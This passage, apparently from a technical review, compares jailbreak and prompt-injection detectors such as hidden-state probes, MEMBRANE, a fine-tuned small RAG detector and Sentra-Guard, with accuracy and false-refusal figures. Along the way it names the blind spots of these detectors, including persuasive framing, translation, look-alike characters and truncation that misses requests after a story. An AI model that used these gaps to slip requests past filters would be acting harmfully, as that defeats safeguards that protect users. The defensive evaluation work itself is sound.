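Other detectors use hidden states, the vectors that a language model's layers produce as it processes a prompt. An LLM may have to identify the underlying request in a framed or encoded prompt before it can answer, and its hidden states could contain that information. An operator who runs its own LLM can read them with little extra computation, but a customer of a closed model would have to run a second model to obtain hidden states.

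It is unclear how much these detectors rely on intent. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained simple classifiers on counts of words and short phrases, using the same data splits as for its hidden-state classifiers. The simple classifiers were 84 to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%, and nearly matched the hidden-state ones. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found a modest advantage for hidden states on toxic text, with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95 compared with 0.90 for word counts. On toxicity and jailbreaks, word counts reached 0.90 to 0.98, although the paper cautions that standard tests overstate their robustness.

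The near-perfect classifier in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* averages the tokens' starting vectors without running the model's layers, so its result is not evidence for hidden states. If such a simple input separates a benchmark's attacks from its harmless prompts, a richer signal can do well on that benchmark without representing intent. When Siska and Sankaran trained and tested on data from different sources, TF-IDF caught only 11% of the known jailbreaks.

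Hidden-state detectors may have different blind spots from embedding filters. On Llama-3, the hidden-state detector MTK missed nearly all harmful requests with machine-generated suffixes, while the embedding filter Reflex-Guard caught every request with a noisy suffix, probably at a similar false positive rate. The two tests used different prompts, so they only weakly suggest that the detectors would complement each other, and a proper test would run both on the same attacks.

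### Descriptions of a prompt's aim

Another way to reduce the effect of framing is to embed a description of what a prompt is trying to do. Two prompts might tell unrelated stories, but a language model could describe both as using fiction to get instructions for fraud. The embeddings of those descriptions should be close together.

A simpler version describes each prompt with a few numbers. In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained language models to rate medical students' messages to simulated patients for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. A random forest that used only these four ratings caught 50 of 61 jailbreak attempts and wrongly flagged 17 of 220 other messages. The broad definition of a jailbreak included unprofessional and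 off-topic messages, and the study has no embedding classifier for comparison. The ratings suit a service with a narrow purpose because relevance has a clear meaning there.

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores written descriptions in place of raw attacks. Each entry names an attack's strategy, the action it requests and its intended harm. It also states when to block such a request and when to permit a harmless one that looks similar. For example, an entry about persuasive requests for weapons would block a fictional scene that asks for operational detail but permit a discussion of safety procedures.

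The system embeds the entries and retrieves those closest to the incoming prompt. An LLM discards irrelevant entries, and a guard LLM processes the rest with the prompt and decides whether to block the prompt. The guard receives every prompt, even if the search finds nothing useful, so it can catch an attack whose embedding is far from every entry.

Choi and colleagues added the components one at a time, using Qwen3-8B as both the guard and the LLM it protected. The results are averages over plain harmful requests from HarmBench and six kinds of jailbreak.

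| Version | Attacks answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 52.8% | 4.3% |
| With similar past prompts and their verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% |
| With descriptions of attacks | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| With conditions for blocking and permitting | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| With a harmless counterpart for each attack | 13.2% | 3.7% |
| With irrelevant entries discarded | 11.2% | 3.9% |

Descriptions stopped far more attacks than raw examples did, but false refusals rose sevenfold. Adding harmless counterparts removed most of those false refusals without letting more attacks through. The version with counterparts still refused 1.8 percentage points more harmless requests than the raw-example version, but this explains little of its advantage in stopping attacks. Blocking another 2% of prompts at random would have reduced the raw-example version's rate of answered attacks only from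 42.4% to about 41.6%.

The gain was smaller on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for LLM agents. The version with counterparts let 22.3% of attacks through, compared with 30.3% for raw examples, and both refused about 13% of harmless tasks.

This experiment compares descriptions with raw examples, but it does not show why the descriptions help, because they change both the entries the embedder retrieves and the text given to the guard LLM. The incoming prompt is still embedded without a description, so a long story can dominate its vector. To isolate the effect on retrieval, an evaluator could search by description but give the guard raw examples, as before. A separate test could embed a description of the incoming prompt too and block on similarity alone.

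Persuasive framing remained the hardest problem. The complete system blocked every attack that altered the order of characters, but it let through 22% of those that used persuasion and 53% of persuasion attacks on agents. In a separate test, Choi and colleagues gave the system a smaller memory that contained no persuasion attacks, and it let 47% of them through. After it learned from a stream of such attacks, it let through 27%, but false refusals rose from 2.5% to 5.4%.

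The harmless counterparts in the HarmBench tests were written for the study, but OR-Bench-Hard is an independent collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On that collection, the memory reduced false refusals from 57% to 34%, which is still too many for most services. The full system takes 12.9 seconds per prompt, or 2.3 seconds without the step that discards irrelevant entries, compared with less than 0.04 seconds for Reflex-Guard.

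### Small language models as detectors

A small language model can learn to recognise attacks directly from the text of a prompt, with no codebook. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model to read a user's question together with the documents retrieved to answer it. This gives the detector context that an embedder normally lacks, such as whether "Delete all previous output" appears in a software manual, where it is ordinary advice, or in a news article, where it is suspicious.

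On test data from the same generator as the training data, the fine-tuned model caught 99.4% of injections with a false positive rate of 2.6%. ProtectAI's detector, which read only the documents, caught 88.8% with a false positive rate of 7.0%. Rai also tested both on 120 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair share a sentence that is a legitimate instruction in one and an attack in the other. The fine-tuned model classified both documents correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI's detector.

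Most of the advantage remained when Rai removed the user's question. The model still caught about 307 of 311 attacks, compared with 309 before, and flagged 13 of 342 harmless documents instead of 9. Rai did not repeat this test on the 120 pairs, where the question should matter most. The surrounding document alone may have been enough to classify many of them.

Rai regards passages that contain false facts but no injected instructions as outside the detector's scope. The detector caught 0.7% of 300 such passages, while the same model caught 14.3% before fine-tuning. Each check takes 293 to 404 milliseconds, mainly because the model writes a short explanation before its verdict. That is far faster than MEMBRANE but roughly ten times slower than Reflex-Guard.

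### Running different detectors in parallel

*Sentra-Guard* combines several of these approaches. After translating a prompt into English, it runs three detectors at the same time: an embedding search over known harmful and harmless prompts, a fine-tuned classifier, and a general language model that judges whether the text fits the label "harmful". A weighted sum gives the final score:

S = w₁ P_C + w₂ R + w₃ P_Z

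P_C is the classifier's score, R is the search score and P_Z is the general model's score. All three detectors check every prompt, so one can catch an attack that the others miss. But a weighted sum can cancel out a single strong warning, as averaging does with several embedders. People review the uncertain cases and add confirmed attacks to the search index.

The paper reports one miss in 24,145 attacks, a prompt with look-alike characters. It credits the combination for this result, but the only component it tests alone is the general language model, which caught 86.2%. Without separate results for the classifier and the embedding search, it is unclear whether the combination helped, because the classifier alone might have caught almost everything.

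The description of the test also contains contradictions. The test set was supposed to be 15% of the HarmBench-28K benchmark. If the name means 28,000 prompts, that is about 4,200, far fewer than 24,145. The paper describes a second dataset as reserved for evaluation but also lists it among the classifier's training data, so some test prompts may have been in the training set. The reported time of 47 milliseconds for the whole system is also doubtful, because the system has to wait for the general model's score, and that model alone took 385 milliseconds.

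The system also cuts each prompt to 64 tokens before classification, so a request that follows a few sentences of story would never reach the classifier.

### What a second stage can recover

Running a slow detector on every prompt is expensive, so many operators would prefer a cascade, in which a fast screen selects prompts for a slower judge to examine. If the judge sees only the prompts that the screen flagged, it can clear false positives but cannot catch malicious prompts that the screen missed, so the cascade's recall cannot exceed the screen's.

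The judge can still help indirectly, because the operator can lower the first threshold and rely on the judge to clear the extra false positives. At about 1% FPR, Alanova and colleagues' codebook caught about a fifth of translated attacks on prompt-injection-safety. At a much lower threshold it caught 78.5% of one set of Chinese translations and flagged 36.4% of harmless prompts. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 as a judge caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and flagged about 9% of harmless prompts. If those rates applied to the prompts that the codebook flagged, the cascade would have

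recall = 0.785 × 0.997 = 78%
FPR = 0.364 × 0.09 = 3.3%

This is much better than the codebook alone, but more than a third of harmless traffic would go to the judge, and 22% of attacks would never reach the judge. The real false-positive rate would probably be higher, because harmless prompts that resemble attacks are harder for any judge to clear.

A cascade can also send on only the prompts about which the first screen is uncertain. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* tested several such designs with bge-small as the first stage. One passed uncertain prompts to a fallback model, and another used a small learned combiner to rescore them. Recall at 1% FPR was as follows:

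| Detector | Attacks from training sources | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| bge-small alone | 51% | 19% |
| Uncertain prompts to a fallback model | 6% | 8% |
| Uncertain prompts to a learned combiner | 10% | 2% |

The combiner improved the overall balance of errors on both test sets but caught far fewer attacks at a strict threshold. This is probably because the two stages' scores were not on a common scale, so a few harmless prompts received very high scores. The HarmBench test had only 384 harmless prompts, so if four of them scored above every attack, recall at 1% FPR would fall to zero. These designs also miss any attack that the embedder confidently scores as harmless, which may happen with a well-framed request.

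To recover confident misses, the operator needs to select prompts for the judge by something other than their similarity to known attacks. Unusual token lengths could identify disguised prompts, and a language the screen was not calibrated for could identify translated ones. An attack written as a fluent story has neither feature, but a random sample of the traffic that passed would include some of these attacks. If a screen passes a million prompts a day, and one in 1,000 is an attack from a family it misses, a random 1% sample would contain about ten such attacks. A judge with a 9% false-positive rate would also flag about 900 harmless prompts from the sample, which someone would have to sort through before adding the new attacks to the codebook.
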